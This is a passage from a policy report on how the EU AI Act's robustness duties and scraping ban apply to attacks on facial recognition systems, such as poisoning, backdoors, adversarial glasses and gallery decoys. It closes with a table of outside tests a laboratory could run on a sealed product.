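The EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be resistant to attack. Under Annex III of the Act, as adopted in 2024, this class includes remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The annex excludes systems that only verify a claimed identity, such as face unlock on a phone. In 2026 the European Commission issued draft guidelines on how to classify systems, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers suppliers who sell in the EU wherever they are based, so it would apply to an American company with European customers.

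Article 15, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces in full, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must withstand outsiders who try to change its results by exploiting its weaknesses. "Where appropriate", the supplier must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err.

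The article therefore covers most of the attacks in this report by name. A manipulated training picture is data poisoning, an extractor with a backdoor is a poisoned component, and printed glasses produce an input designed to cause a mistake. Pictures planted in the gallery are harder to classify. A FoggySight decoy doesn't alter the training set, and nobody submits it as a probe, though the extractor does process it once the crawler collects it. A supplier could argue that the named categories leave it out, but the general duty to withstand outsiders is broader than the list, and a decoy plainly exploits a weakness of the system.

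The rule is harder to apply to a false caption, because the extractor makes no error and the person who wrote the caption may never have thought about face search.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs, for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. This may matter to operators who add each identified probe to the gallery, though it is debatable whether adding pictures counts as learning when the extractor stays the same.

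### No pass mark yet, and a later date

Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it does not list the attacks a supplier must test against or set a maximum success rate for them. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out in *AI contracts* that the security measures need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. This allows a lighter test for a system in a small office than for one at a national border, but it also lets a supplier call almost any effort appropriate.

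OwnYourAI's *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of a paper on the subject, notes that the Act uses "robustness" and "cybersecurity" inconsistently. The paper proposes using "cybersecurity" for resistance to adversarial attacks and "robustness" for resistance to accidental faults. Under those definitions, good results on blurred pictures would not satisfy the rules about attackers. The paper also calls for clearer technical standards and measurements.

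The EU has postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which gives suppliers more time to prepare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to make this change. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the new date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Until the duties apply, a European buyer who wants evidence about attacks has to ask for it in the contract.

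### The ban on scraping

Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*). The ban has applied since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* observes that it targets steps taken before anyone runs a search.

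A company can't make up for a banned gallery by testing its extractor thoroughly. But the ban covers databases for recognition and doesn't mention extractors trained on scraped pictures. A European police force could search its own mugshots with an extractor trained on millions of web photographs, and the ban would not obviously stop it. Any backdoor planted in those photographs would then fall under Article 15. Netzpolitik.org found that nobody enforces the scraping ban, which is a reason not to expect too much from Article 15, since the duty it imposes is much vaguer.

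### Should adversarial testing be a condition of use?

Clearview treats NIST's results as sufficient confirmation of its platform, which is arguably reasonable for investigative leads. NIST assumes in its description of an investigation that a person always reviews the candidates. If detectives then look for independent evidence, a successful disguise deprives them of a lead, much as gloves deprive them of fingerprints, and a planted picture wastes some of their time. Testing for attacks would not have helped Reid or Lipps, who needed detectives to check where they had been.

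The case fails when detectives skip that work, and skipping it is more dangerous when people wear disguises, because lookalikes then make up a larger share of the results. Synack's *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* argues that high-risk systems need adversarial testing to produce evidence, since policies only describe intentions. Synack sells security testing and would profit from such a requirement, but its point about evidence is sound, because even a high accuracy score can't show how a product behaves under attack.

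An outside laboratory could do part of this work without seeing inside the product.

| Attack | Test with a sealed program | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses, patches or face paint | Photograph the same people with and without them and search the same gallery | Patterns computed with the product's own weights |
| Cloaks and decoys | Add altered pictures to the gallery and count how often the right person disappears from the list | Tools that appear later |
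| Backdoor | Try triggers from published attacks | Any trigger the tester doesn't think of |
| False caption | None, because the program compares only faces | The whole problem |

The tests in the first two rows need only volunteers, a printer and published software, so cost is a weak reason to skip them. Looking for a backdoor is harder, and the buyer would do better to ask where the training pictures came from and how the vendor cleaned them.

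It makes sense to require such tests first where a match takes effect without review, such as when a system opens a door or lets a traveller through a gate, because nobody may notice a successful impersonation. For police searches, disclosure and independent evidence would prevent more harm than a robustness certificate, which could make officers more confident in a wrong match. Where police rely on a test, the test report should list the extractor version and the attacks tried, because the result may not hold after the next update.
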